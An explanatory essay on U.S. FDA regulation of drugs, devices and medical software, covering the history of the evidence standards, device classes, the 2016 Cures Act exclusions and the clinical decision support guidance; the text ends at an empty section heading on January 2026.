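# Why software escaped the evidentiary standards imposed on drugs and devices

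## What drugs and devices must prove before sale

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs, and which of the riskier medical devices, companies may sell. A company with a new drug first has to run controlled trials in people and show that the drug does what its label claims. Medical software gets different treatment. Hospitals now use programs that read mammograms, look for signs of stroke on brain scans and predict which patients will develop sepsis, and most of these programs went on sale without a controlled trial behind them. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every device with AI or machine learning that the FDA had let onto the market by December 5, 2025. Only three of the 1,357 had a trial that measured things like deaths, serious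 illness or hospital readmissions. (They searched public registries and journals, so they would have missed studies that companies kept to themselves.)

Drugs and devices have quite different standards, though people often describe software as having escaped both. Most hardware, like software, never had to meet the stricter one.

### The disasters behind the laws

Before 1938 a company could sell a new drug without testing it for safety. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The company's lab checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company sent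 out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" and that more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field staff to the search and recovered 234 of the 240 gallons. It could charge Massengill only with misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. If the company had called it a "solution," the FDA would have had no case.

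Congress had been fighting over a new drug law since 1933, and the deaths led it to pass the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938. The act required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. It also gave the FDA control over medical devices, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, but it didn't require device makers to show anything before sale.

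The effectiveness requirement came in 1962, after the sleeping pill thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market, and news reports about her built support for a stronger law. Congress then passed the pending Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Although thalidomide was a safety disaster, the main change was that companies now had to prove their drugs worked. The FDA also reviewed older drugs, and in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate 4,000 that it had approved on safety alone. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that commercial success by itself wasn't substantial evidence that a drug was safe and effective.

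Device makers faced no such requirement until 1976. The disaster in their case was the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that the A. H. Robins Company began selling in 1971. Robins didn't need the FDA's permission because it sold the Shield as a device, not a drug. Women who used it developed pelvic infections, some who became pregnant with it in place had septic miscarriages, and several died. Robins stopped American sales in 1974, and two years later Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments. Devices range from tongue depressors to heart valves, so instead of copying the drug law, Congress sorted them by risk and reserved full review for the riskiest group.

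### What counts as proof

The drug standard is "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. In the U.S. Code, Congress defined this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts. The investigations must allow such experts to fairly conclude that the drug will have the effect its maker claims. Controls are needed because patients get better on their own, they respond to placebos, and doctors who hope a drug works tend to see it working. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, the purpose of a drug study is to separate the drug's effect from these other influences. Usually that means giving the drug to one group and something else to a similar group.

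A drug can meet the substantial evidence standard without proof that patients live longer. The evidence has to match the claim, and the FDA sometimes accepts a substitute measure for the outcome patients care about. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) gives the example of imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. National cancer statistics later showed a drop in deaths.

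Devices must meet a standard of "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness." Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), there is reasonable assurance of safety when a device's probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks, given adequate directions and warnings, and of effectiveness when using the device will give "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the people it's meant for. Both judgments rest on "valid scientific evidence," a much wider category than any in the drug rules. It includes well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a device already on sale. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions don't count.

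In a dispute over Cothyrobal, a drug the FDA had refused to approve, the judges restated the rule that uncontrolled or partially controlled drug studies aren't sufficient proof on their own (the opinion is available on Justia). For a device, however, the FDA can accept a partially controlled study as valid scientific evidence.

Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, well-controlled investigations are the normal basis for judging whether a device is effective, as they are for drugs. But Congress loosened this standard for devices in several ways. The investigations must include clinical ones only "where appropriate," and the FDA may accept other valid scientific evidence if it finds that evidence sufficient. When the FDA tells a company what clinical data to collect for a high-risk device, it must consider the "least burdensome" way of evaluating effectiveness.

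### Device classes and the three routes to market

How much evidence a maker has to produce depends mostly on the device's class. Class I is for devices, such as elastic bandages, that are safe enough under "general controls" like registering with the FDA, labeling honestly and following good manufacturing practice. Class II is for types of device that need more than this and that the FDA knows enough about to write "special controls," such as performance standards, patient registries or guidelines on what data to submit. Most software that analyzes medical images is in class II.

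A device falls into class III if it meets two conditions. The FDA doesn't have enough information to write adequate controls for it, and the device supports life, is of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or presents a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

Premarket approval (PMA) is the standard route for class III devices. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the maker must submit full reports of all safety and effectiveness investigations that it knows or reasonably should know about, and describe the device's components, principles of operation and manufacturing methods. The FDA judges each device on that device's own evidence. PMA is the closest devices come to the drug process and usually involves a clinical study, though the study doesn't have to be randomized. The FDA must also consider whether controls after sale would let it require less effectiveness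 data beforehand.

Most devices that go through any FDA review use the 510(k), named after a section of the 1938 Act. The maker tries to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The company may need to supply test data, and sometimes clinical data, to support this comparison, but it doesn't have to prove from scratch that the device helps patients. If the FDA agrees that the two are equivalent, the new device goes into the same class as its predicate, under the same requirements. If the FDA disagrees, the device goes into class III, as the FDA explained in *The 510(k) Program* (2014).

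The De Novo route exists to keep harmless new devices out of class III, where they would otherwise go by default. Under current federal regulations (eCFR), a maker can request De Novo review after the FDA rejects its 510(k), or right away if it finds no suitable predicate. The maker must show, with evidence about the device itself, that general or special controls are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it puts the device in class I or II and sets the controls for all devices of that type. Other companies can then use the device as a predicate in the easier 510(k) process.

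### Four things "it works" can mean

Cardiac amyloidosis is a disease in which misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle and stiffens it. A company might write software that looks for signs of the disease in an electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity. When the company tells a hospital that the software works, it could be making any of four claims.

1. **The code does what its designers specified.** It opens the right files, doesn't crash, and gives the same answer when someone runs the same ECG twice. Engineers can check all of this without a single patient.

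2. **The output is accurate.** Testers run the software on ECGs from people whose diagnosis they already know. They measure sensitivity (the share of sick people the software flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly leaves alone). Suppose both are 90 percent, and 1 person in 100 has the disease. Out of 10,000 people, the software flags 90 of the 100 who are sick, along with 990 of the 9,900 who aren't. Only about one flag in twelve is right, which is not what most people would guess from "90 percent accurate."

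3. **The output changes decisions.** Cardiologists might stop paying attention after enough false alarms, or they might have ordered the right scan anyway. Developers can get part of an answer from a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software. That still only measures what doctors conclude in a test, and they may behave differently on a busy ward.

4. **Patients do better.** An earlier diagnosis has to lead to treatment, and the treatment has to do more good than harm. The harm includes whatever happens to the 990 healthy people who now need more tests. To find out, somebody has to compare patients whose doctors had the software with similar patients whose doctors didn't.

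A company can be right about any one of these and wrong about the next. Even when companies run trials, they mostly test only accuracy. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for 34 devices, and 28 of those trials used accuracy or another surrogate as the main measure.

### The same heart test under four sets of rules

The company could also target the same disease with a different kind of product. The evidence it must show the FDA before sale depends heavily on which kind it picks.

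| Product | Legal status | What the company must show the FDA before sale | Kind of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injected tracer that binds to the protein and shows up on a scan | Drug | Laboratory and manufacturing data before the first human test, then at least one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence | Accurate detection in living patients |
| An implanted sensor that diagnoses the disease and adjusts treatment by itself | Class III device, PMA | Full reports of every safety and effectiveness study, plus design and manufacturing details, usually with a clinical study | Working code, accuracy and clinically significant results |
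| Software that reads an ECG and flags patients for a cardiologist | Class II device, 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate, plus any special controls, often with accuracy tests on stored ECGs | Working code and accuracy |
| Software that lists the warning signs already in a patient's record and shows the doctor its reasons | Not a device | Nothing | None |

The maker claims that the tracer detects protein in the heart, so the trials have to show that it does. Even under the drug rules, the company doesn't necessarily have to prove that patients live longer. The main difference from the ECG software is that the drug rules require better evidence of accuracy, from a trial that the company plans in advance and runs on actual patients.

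The ECG software might also not qualify for the easier route through class II. If no earlier device does anything similar, the company must first submit a De Novo request.

The last product is regulated as it is only because of its different design. In 2016 Congress removed some software functions from the legal definition of a device, including certain tools that let a clinician check the reasons behind a recommendation. The change didn't cover software that analyzes medical images or signals such as ECGs, so the ECG software remains a device even if a clinician can check the reasons behind its recommendations.

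### Software wasn't alone

Most hardware devices don't go through anything like a drug trial either. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on more than 50,000 devices that companies had listed with the FDA between fiscal years 2003 and 2007. About two-thirds were exempt from premarket review, 31 percent had come through the 510(k) process, and only about 1 percent had premarket approval. The exact shares have probably changed since then, but the FDA has exempted more types of device, and Congress hasn't moved most devices toward premarket approval.

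The 510(k) group has included implants such as surgical mesh and metal-on-metal artificial hips, as well as simpler devices like thermometers. Abulibdeh and colleagues' claim that implantable devices can't be adopted without proof of clinical impact therefore seems too strong. They also acknowledge that they had no comparison group of devices without AI. Their count of three in 1,357 is strikingly low, but it can't show whether AI software has less evidence behind it than, say, infusion pumps.

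Software looks unusual in the last row of the table. A company that makes tongue depressors can skip premarket review, but because tongue depressors are devices, it generally still has to register with the FDA and follow the general controls. A company whose software falls outside the definition of a device doesn't have to do either.

### The drug standard has loosened too

The standard for drugs has also changed. The FDA generally read "investigations," plural, as requiring two trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, which could be data on a related disease, results from similar drugs or a well-understood biological mechanism. More than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had just one pivotal trial (the main trial supporting approval), according to BioPharma Dive. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used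 for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 through 2024 and found that, starting in 2017, approvals most often relied on one study.

In February 2026 Prasad and Makary, who were then the head of the FDA's biologics center and the FDA commissioner, announced that one trial would be the new default. They start with the best argument for the old policy of requiring two. If companies test a drug that does nothing, chance alone will make it look good in about 250 of every 10,000 trials. Requiring two successful trials reduces that to about 6 in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025). They reply that this matters most when companies test drugs more or less blindly, and that modern companies know much more about how a drug works before they reach a large trial. They also estimate that a single pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million.

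Whether this is a good trade depends on how many of the drugs that reach a large trial work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, 100 of them work, and each trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works. With one trial each, about 90 effective drugs pass along with about 22 ineffective ones, so about a fifth of the drugs that pass don't work. Requiring a second trial cuts the expected number of ineffective drugs to less than one, but also rejects about 9 more effective drugs. If 500 of the 1,000 work, a single trial passes 450 effective drugs and only 12 or 13 ineffective ones. Prasad and Makary are in effect betting that drug development looks more like the second case, and that the confirmatory evidence will identify the ineffective drugs that pass.

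FDA officials deny that requiring only one pivotal trial for most drugs relaxes the standard. They argue that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one, and that reviewers will now examine the single trial more closely. The agency may still ask for a second trial, for example when a drug's mechanism is vague or when the first trial measured a stand-in for the real outcome. Former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*.

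In June the FDA followed up with a revised draft of its guidance to companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), and took comments until September 22. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that the statute hasn't changed. It argues that the FDA has made the old exception, relying on one trial, the default, and may now have to justify asking for a second. But the FDA prefers trials that measure how patients actually fare, where that's feasible, and warns that the usual statistical threshold may be too lenient for a drug that already seemed unlikely to work. For a drug with strong supporting evidence, it may accept a weaker result than before.

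A drug company that might once have planned two large trials can now expect to run one. The company with the heart tracer still has to run that trial, but its competitor with the ECG software probably doesn't if it can find a predicate.

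## Which software counts as a medical device

The ECG software needs clearance only because the law counts it as a medical device. In 1976 Congress wrote a definition broad enough to cover most medical software. The FDA never enforced it that broadly, and in 2016 Congress excluded five kinds of software from the definition.

### Why the definition covers software

To count as a medical device, a product must belong to a listed category, and its maker must intend it for a medical use. The list starts with "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance" and also includes implants, lab reagents and any "similar or related article," plus their components, parts and accessories. Medical uses include diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and affecting the structure or function of the body.

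Plenty of software has a medical use, but it's harder to see how a program could be an instrument or a machine, and the word "software" isn't on the list. Harvey Rudolph, an official in the FDA's device center, gave the agency's answer at an FDA workshop in January 1996. Much software counted because it was a component of a device or an accessory to one, he said, and the rest probably counted as a "contrivance."

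Companies were already filing 510(k)s with the FDA for software in 1980, according to the law firm Mintz's *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021).

Vincent Brannigan, a professor at the University of Maryland, thought the FDA was wrong to count programs as devices if they use stored rules and data to evaluate a patient but never examine or treat anyone. He accepted that software inside a device was part of the device. In 1986 he told a House committee that FDA staff saw software as "some kind of new bedpan," to be regulated like the other objects they oversaw. He also cited an unpublished 1982 decision in which a federal court in Michigan held that items that only transfer information aren't devices. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) recounts the dispute.

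Kim sides with Brannigan and calls the FDA's choice a category error. Kim's evidence includes a definition of a device that an international group of regulators, the FDA among them, published in 2013. The group copied the American definition almost word for word, but added "software" and dropped "contrivance." Kim takes this as a hint that the group thought the American wording didn't cover software. But the group may have added the word only for clarity, as the European Union did in its own definition. In 2016 Congress wrote that "device" does not include certain software functions, which would have been pointless if software could never be a device.

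I find Kim's point about AI more persuasive.

 Engineers write ordinary software function by function, so a reviewer can read the code and check each step. A machine-learning model gets its behavior from training, and the code around it reveals little about what it will do. Kim compares reviewing such a model as software to judging a drug by the safety of its capsule. That is a good argument for different tests, but AI can need different tests and still be a device. If it weren't one, the FDA would have to find some other authority over it or wait for Congress to provide one. (Kim suggests regulating it as a drug or creating a new FDA center for it.)

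### The doctor who could step in

The FDA first set out which software it would regulate in September 1987, in a draft policy on "computer products." Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, list the four kinds of product that the agency proposed to exempt from registration and premarket notification:

- general-purpose products
- products that licensed practitioners made for their own practice
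- products for teaching and non-clinical research
- products that gave people an opportunity for "competent human intervention"

The exemption for human intervention mattered most. The idea was that a trained person could check the output against their own judgment and reject a wrong answer before it reached the patient. If a program calculates an insulin dose and shows it to a doctor, who then writes the order, the program is exempt. If it sends the dose straight to a pump, nobody can step in, and the company has to notify the FDA before selling it. Under the draft, a product that fit none of the exemptions and had no equivalent on the market needed premarket approval.

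A doctor may have the opportunity to catch a program's mistake but lack the time or skill to do so. When a program interprets an ECG, for example, a cardiologist can read the same tracing and disagree. At the 1996 workshop, the FDA reviewer Mark Massi said the agency worried less about an algorithm's performance when an appropriate physician checked its output. But general clinicians used these machines too, so the FDA routinely asked for performance statistics on every diagnosis a machine could report. It did exempt a few standalone ECG programs from premarket notification when it decided they weren't accessories to a device it had already classified.

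The agency also left "library" software unregulated. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) describes this as software that stores, retrieves and passes on the kind of information people used to get from textbooks and journals.

In 1989 the FDA issued a second draft that largely repeated the first, and it never finalized either. Rudolph told the 1996 workshop that no software policy existed, only a draft that had been around for several years. Watson and colleagues, most of whom worked for a company that sold software treatments, say the 1989 draft was the agency's operational policy for almost 20 years, but it was 16 years by the FDA's dates.

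Every device is subject to registration, manufacturing rules and premarket review unless a regulation exempts it. Rudolph also said the agency wanted a policy because applying all these requirements rigorously to software would be "a tremendous burden" on the FDA and on medicine. He wanted to sort programs by how much harm a failure could do, considering factors such as how serious the disease was, how quickly someone would act on the output and how clear the algorithm was.

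Programs for computer-aided diagnosis were among the riskier software. In 1995 the FDA gave premarket approval to two systems that rechecked Pap smears, after reviewing clinical data from both companies. The approvals covered only slides that a human screener had already called normal.

The FDA and the National Library of Medicine scheduled a two-day workshop on software regulation for September 1996, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA to hold medical software hearing* (1996). No general policy followed, and in 2005 the FDA withdrew its 1989 draft policy. Officially, it did so because medical software had multiplied and become more varied and complex, and the draft no longer dealt with all the issues, according to the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022). The agency has since classified software one type at a time.

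### What made software fail

While the general policy stalled, the FDA changed how device companies had to develop software. In October 1996 it published a new quality rule that required "design controls," which meant companies had to plan, document and test a design before putting it into production. The FDA had explained that March that it had found design defects in products as simple as patient lifts and as critical as pacemakers and ventilators. The rule applied design controls even to class I devices if they ran on software.

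The FDA justified this partly with a study of software-related recalls from fiscal years 1983 through 1991. Design errors caused over 90 percent of the software failures, and the company had generally not validated the software before routine production. For devices of all kinds, the FDA had traced about 44 percent of the quality problems behind recalls to design.

The 90 percent figure is less surprising than it sounds. A factory can make a bad pacemaker from a good design, but a copy of a program is almost always identical to the original, so nearly any fault in the copy was already in the original. The study covered only failures that led to recalls, so it doesn't show how often software failed overall or how many patients it hurt.

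A regulator can't catch a design error in software by inspecting finished copies, so someone has to check the design and the testing before release. The FDA could require this only for devices, and a company whose product no longer counted as a device could drop these controls.

To decide how closely to examine each program, reviewers also graded it by "level of concern," meaning how badly a hidden failure or design flaw could hurt a patient or operator. In a notice about its draft *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices Containing Software* (1996), the FDA admitted that this grading process had confused both its own reviewers and the industry.

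### The FDA steps back

From 2011 on, the FDA narrowed its oversight of software mostly by announcing what it would not enforce. Under this practice, called enforcement discretion, the product is still a device and the law still applies to it, but the agency chooses not to act.

One early case was the medical device data system, a product that moves, stores, converts or displays data from a device without changing the data or controlling the device. An example is software that collects carbon dioxide readings from a ventilator and sends them to a central database. These systems were in class III by default because they were new. The FDA moved them to class I in 2011, and in February 2015 it said it wouldn't enforce the device requirements for them.

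Phone apps raised the same problem on a much larger scale. In a draft from 2011, the FDA proposed to apply its rules to only a subset of them, and it finalized the policy in September 2013. The policy divides apps into three groups:

1. Apps that aren't devices.
2. Apps that are or may be devices but pose so little risk that the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules.
3. Apps that are devices and could endanger a patient if they didn't work as intended.

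The FDA concentrates on the riskiest group, including apps that process physiological signals such as heartbeats. The phone itself can add to the risk. A radiologist who reads a scan on a small, low-contrast screen in a bright room may miss something that would be obvious on a proper monitor.

In a 2012 law, Congress told the FDA to work with the federal health IT office and the Federal Communications Commission on a risk-based framework for health software. In their April 2014 report, the three agencies sorted software into administrative functions, such as billing; health management functions, such as ordering drugs and looking up results; and medical device functions, such as detecting tumors on scans. They put most clinical decision support in the health management group. The FDA said it didn't intend to focus on health management software, even where it met the legal definition of a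 device.

### The push for a statute

Software companies weren't satisfied with promises the FDA could take back. In 2013 the FDA and its foreign counterparts had defined "software as a medical device" as software that has its own medical purpose and isn't part of a hardware device. According to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures* (Evans and Ossorio, 2018), the industry feared this was the start of a broad program to regulate standalone software and pressed Congress for clarification.

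Representative Marsha Blackburn introduced the SOFTWARE Act in October 2013, with cosponsors from both parties. It would have kept a narrow group of "medical software" under the FDA and freed most of the rest. Senators Deb Fischer and Angus King introduced the PROTECT Act in February 2014, with support from IBM and the health records company athenahealth. The mHealth Regulatory Coalition, which represented mobile health companies, opposed the PROTECT Act, arguing that it would also deregulate some high-risk software. In December 2014 Senators Michael Bennet and Orrin Hatch proposed the MEDTECH Act, whose list of exclusions is close to the one Congress eventually passed.

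That list became section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, a law on medical research and product approval that President Obama signed on December 13, 2016. FDLI, an organization for food and drug lawyers, describes the digital health provisions as some of the most intensely negotiated in the act, with FDA staff, technology companies and patient groups involved. Critics of the act as a whole, such as the consumer group Public Citizen, mostly objected to its looser evidence rules for drugs and devices.

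### What Congress took out

Section 3060 removes five types of software function from the definition of a device, so one product can contain some functions that the FDA regulates and others that it doesn't. The platform a function runs on, whether a phone, a hospital server or anything else, makes no difference.

**Administrative support.** This covers billing, scheduling, inventory, insurance eligibility and similar tasks. Shapiro and Newberger (2017), in *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation*, say these obviously aren't medical devices, and the FDA had never treated most of them that way. One task on the list, using past insurance claims to predict how much care people will need, is closer to medicine. An insurer could use such a prediction to decide which patients get extra help.

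**Healthy lifestyle.** Congress excluded software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, as long as it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) gives as examples an app that plays music to help people relax and manage stress, a calorie counter, and a "brain age" game. Before the exclusion, the FDA had listed calorie counters and similar apps among those it was choosing not to regulate. An app that promises to lower the risk of a particular chronic disease doesn't qualify for the exclusion, but the FDA may still choose not to regulate it under its separate wellness policy, revised in 2026.

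Software that stores, transfers or displays patient records equivalent to a paper chart isn't a device if it meets three conditions. Health professionals, or people they supervise, must have created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. The software must be part of a system certified under a voluntary federal program. Its maker must not intend it to interpret or analyze the records to diagnose or treat disease.

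**Moving and displaying data.** Congress also excluded software that transfers, stores, converts or displays lab results and other device data, unless its maker intends it to interpret or analyze the data. The exclusion covers the software in medical device data systems but not the hardware. A program that stores medical images therefore isn't a device, while a disk made specially for storing them still is, although the FDA doesn't enforce the requirements for it. An ordinary network drive was never a device, because its maker doesn't intend it for a medical use.

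**Decision support.** The last exclusion is for certain software that makes recommendations to health professionals and lets them check the reasons.

Evans and Ossorio argue that for much of this list, Congress only made the FDA's earlier choices mandatory. The exclusion for data went further in at least one case. Shapiro and Newberger point out that the FDA had regulated laboratory information systems, the programs that labs use to store and process test data, as class I devices. These systems were exempt from 510(k) review but not from the quality rule. After the act, their makers no longer had to follow the quality rule or any other device requirement, except for functions that analyze the data.

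Congress let the FDA keep regulating any software that meets the criteria for class III, and the act doesn't restrict the agency's authority over software used in making and transfusing blood products.

### Bringing software back

The FDA can also bring back some of what Congress excluded. It can do this for patient records, data software and decision support, but not for administrative or lifestyle software. (A footnote in the FDA's guidance describes the power as covering the first four categories, which doesn't match the statute.)

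The FDA has to find that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, how far the software is meant to support a clinician's judgment, whether the clinician has a reasonable chance to review the basis for its output, and who will use it and where. These factors are close to the criteria Rudolph suggested in 1996 for sorting software. The FDA then has to publish a proposed order with its reasons and evidence, take comments for at least 30 days, and either issue a final order or withdraw the proposal.

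The evidence could be hard to get, because companies whose software isn't a device don't have to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, as device makers do. Before the act, clinicians who noticed even a serious software problem often had no central place to report it, and generally nobody compiled such reports nationally.

Congress requires the Department of Health and Human Services to report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded functions, with input from patients, industry and others. The FDA's first report, in December 2018, drew on published research and public comments and found more benefits than risks to patient safety. This is reasonable evidence that these tools are useful on the whole, but much weaker evidence that no particular product is dangerous, since researchers study only some products and manufacturers don't have to disclose failures.

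### Electronic health records as a test case

Electronic health records have held nearly every legal status that software can have. In May 1997, *FDA weighs policing electronic patient record* warned hospitals that the FDA was considering standards for records software, under the line "New regs could outlaw your records software." The FDA never imposed that kind of approval process. Years later, an agency working group was still deciding when and how to regulate these systems, according to Medtech Insight's *Not Sure If Software Is A Device?*.

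Under the 2016 act, certified systems that only do the job of a paper chart are not devices. An uncertified system that does the same job is still legally a device, but the FDA has said that, based on its current understanding of the risks, it doesn't intend "at this time" to enforce the device requirements for such a system.

| Software | Legal status | How the FDA could start regulating it |
|---|---|---|
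| Certified record system that stores and displays charts | Not a device, by statute | Find a likely risk of serious harm and issue a final order after public comment |
| Uncertified system that does the same | Device, rules not enforced | Change its enforcement policy |
| Personal health record that patients keep for themselves, with no role in diagnosis or treatment | Not a device, because it has no medical use under the main definition | Congress would have to change the law |
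| App for sending photos of a wound to a doctor | Device, rules not enforced | Change its enforcement policy |

A hospital might not notice a difference between the first two systems, since neither vendor has to show the FDA anything. But if something goes wrong, the FDA already has authority to act on the uncertified system, and its guidance gives the vendor no legal right to avoid enforcement. With the certified system, the FDA would first have to bring the function back under the law.

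Enforcement discretion is easier to reverse than a statute, which is useful if a product turns out to be dangerous. Companies wanted a statute because a vendor can't be sure that later officials will make the same choice. Discretion also has a drawback for the public, because the FDA can use it to stop enforcing a law that Congress hasn't changed.

Small changes in what software does can determine whether it counts as a medical device. After the act, the FDA revised one of its examples of software that isn't a device, a tool for managing vaccinations. It changed "assessing" whether a patient needed a vaccine to "documenting" the need. Assessing requires a judgment about the patient, which a paper chart can't make.

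A program that displays a patient's potassium level isn't a device. If it also flags the level as out of range, it is analyzing the result, and the exclusion for displaying data no longer applies. That exclusion also doesn't cover software that ranks intensive care patients by how sick they are. To stay outside the FDA's authority, either program would have to qualify under the exclusion for decision support.

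## Decision support that a clinician can check

A program that flags a low potassium level may still escape the FDA as decision support. Under the U.S. Code, a software function of this kind isn't a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, either about the patient or in general (practice guidelines, for example).
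3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the maker doesn't intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The software has to meet all four criteria. A company that decides its own program qualifies can start selling it without telling the FDA. Tools that advise patients directly remain devices, because the exclusion covers only advice to health professionals.

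### Raw signals and finished results

Whether the ban on images and signals applies depends on how much the data have already been processed. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance now in force, classifies software that works out a potassium level from a test's chemical reaction as a device, but it treats a reading of "4.0" in the patient's record as medical information, which the law allows software to use. One of its examples of permitted software warns a doctor about low potassium after the doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium is low.

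The same distinction applies to heart tracings. Software that analyzes an ECG waveform is a device, but software that processes a cardiologist's note about the ECG may not be. One blood sugar result from a lab is information, while a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two, and it treats even five successive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern.

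This rule is fairly easy to apply, but it's a poor guide to how hard the software is to check. A model that combines forty finished results from a patient's record can be as opaque as one that analyzes a scan. For software like that, the deciding factor is whether the clinician can review the basis for its advice.

### The clinician as the safeguard

Suppose a program suggests a drug for high blood pressure and shows the guideline it used. The doctor could have looked up the guideline, has information about the patient that the program lacks, and is responsible for the prescription. If the program is wrong, the doctor should notice. Requiring a trial of the program would then be a bit like requiring a trial of a textbook.

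The FDA's 1987 draft relied on a similar idea, "competent human intervention," which a clinician could satisfy merely by being able to cancel a wrong order. In 2016, Congress also required that the clinician be able to see the reasons behind the software's recommendation.

Congress wrote the condition in terms of what the maker intends, though, so a company can meet it by building software that lets doctors check the basis for its recommendations, whether or not they do so. The FDA notes that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review that basis, but it doesn't require this in every case.

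### Two drafts and a stricter final version

*Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), the FDA's first draft, set a demanding test. The clinician should be able to reach the same recommendation alone, from publicly available sources. A program that used an undisclosed algorithm to pick a blood pressure drug was a device. But software could give a single answer, or even fairly urgent advice, without being a device if its sources were public. One of the FDA's examples suggested a specific change in a ventilator's oxygen setting for patients with severe lung failure.

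Few machine-learning models could have passed the first draft's test, since a doctor can't rework thousands of learned weights by hand. In September 2019 the FDA issued a second draft that no longer required the sources to be public or the clinician to be able to reach the answer alone. Instead, the developer would have to describe the underlying data and the algorithm's logic in plain language, even if the algorithm was proprietary. The FDA also borrowed a risk scale from an international group of regulators, under which only software that "informs" a clinician's decision, rather than "drives" it, could qualify for the exclusion. If software only informed care for non-serious conditions, the FDA proposed not to enforce its rules even when clinicians couldn't check it.

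The final guidance of September 2022 dropped the risk scale and that promise of leniency. *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance* (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022), the FDA's presentation of the new policy, explains that software could offer a list of options, even a ranked one, without being a device, but it could not give a specific diagnosis or course of treatment, or support time-critical decisions. Software that produced a risk score for a particular disease was a device because the score counted as a specific output.

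The FDA's main reason was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because the software raised no alarm. The FDA argued that a list of options leaves the clinician some thinking to do, while a single answer may not.

Lawyers for software companies replied that Congress hadn't written these limits into the law. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) points out that the law protects software "supporting or providing recommendations" and doesn't mention urgency or how many options the software must give. The firm thought companies had good grounds to sue. It also noted that software could recommend more frequent mammograms to a woman's doctor because of her family history, but became a device if it stated her risk as a number. This seems backwards if the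 goal is to let doctors check the reasoning, because the number would help them.

The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, whose members include developers, clinical societies and insurers, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance, according to Healthcare IT News' *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*. Its lawyer, Bradley Thompson, told RAPS, an organization for regulatory professionals, that in 35 years he had never seen a guidance change so radically between draft and final version. Barbara Evans, the law professor who had co-written an analysis of the 2016 exclusions, filed her own petition arguing that the guidance violated physicians' freedom of speech, according to Medtech Insight's *CDS Final Guidance Infringes On Free Speech, Professor Says*. But Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis detection software, found the clarity helpful, according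 to the trade news site MedTech Dive.

I think critics were right that the FDA had put its limit on urgent software under the wrong condition, but the limit itself was reasonable. Software that warns a doctor to act within minutes can still be "providing recommendations." The limit can reasonably be based on the fourth condition instead, because a doctor with only minutes can't do much independent reviewing.

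### What changed in January 2026

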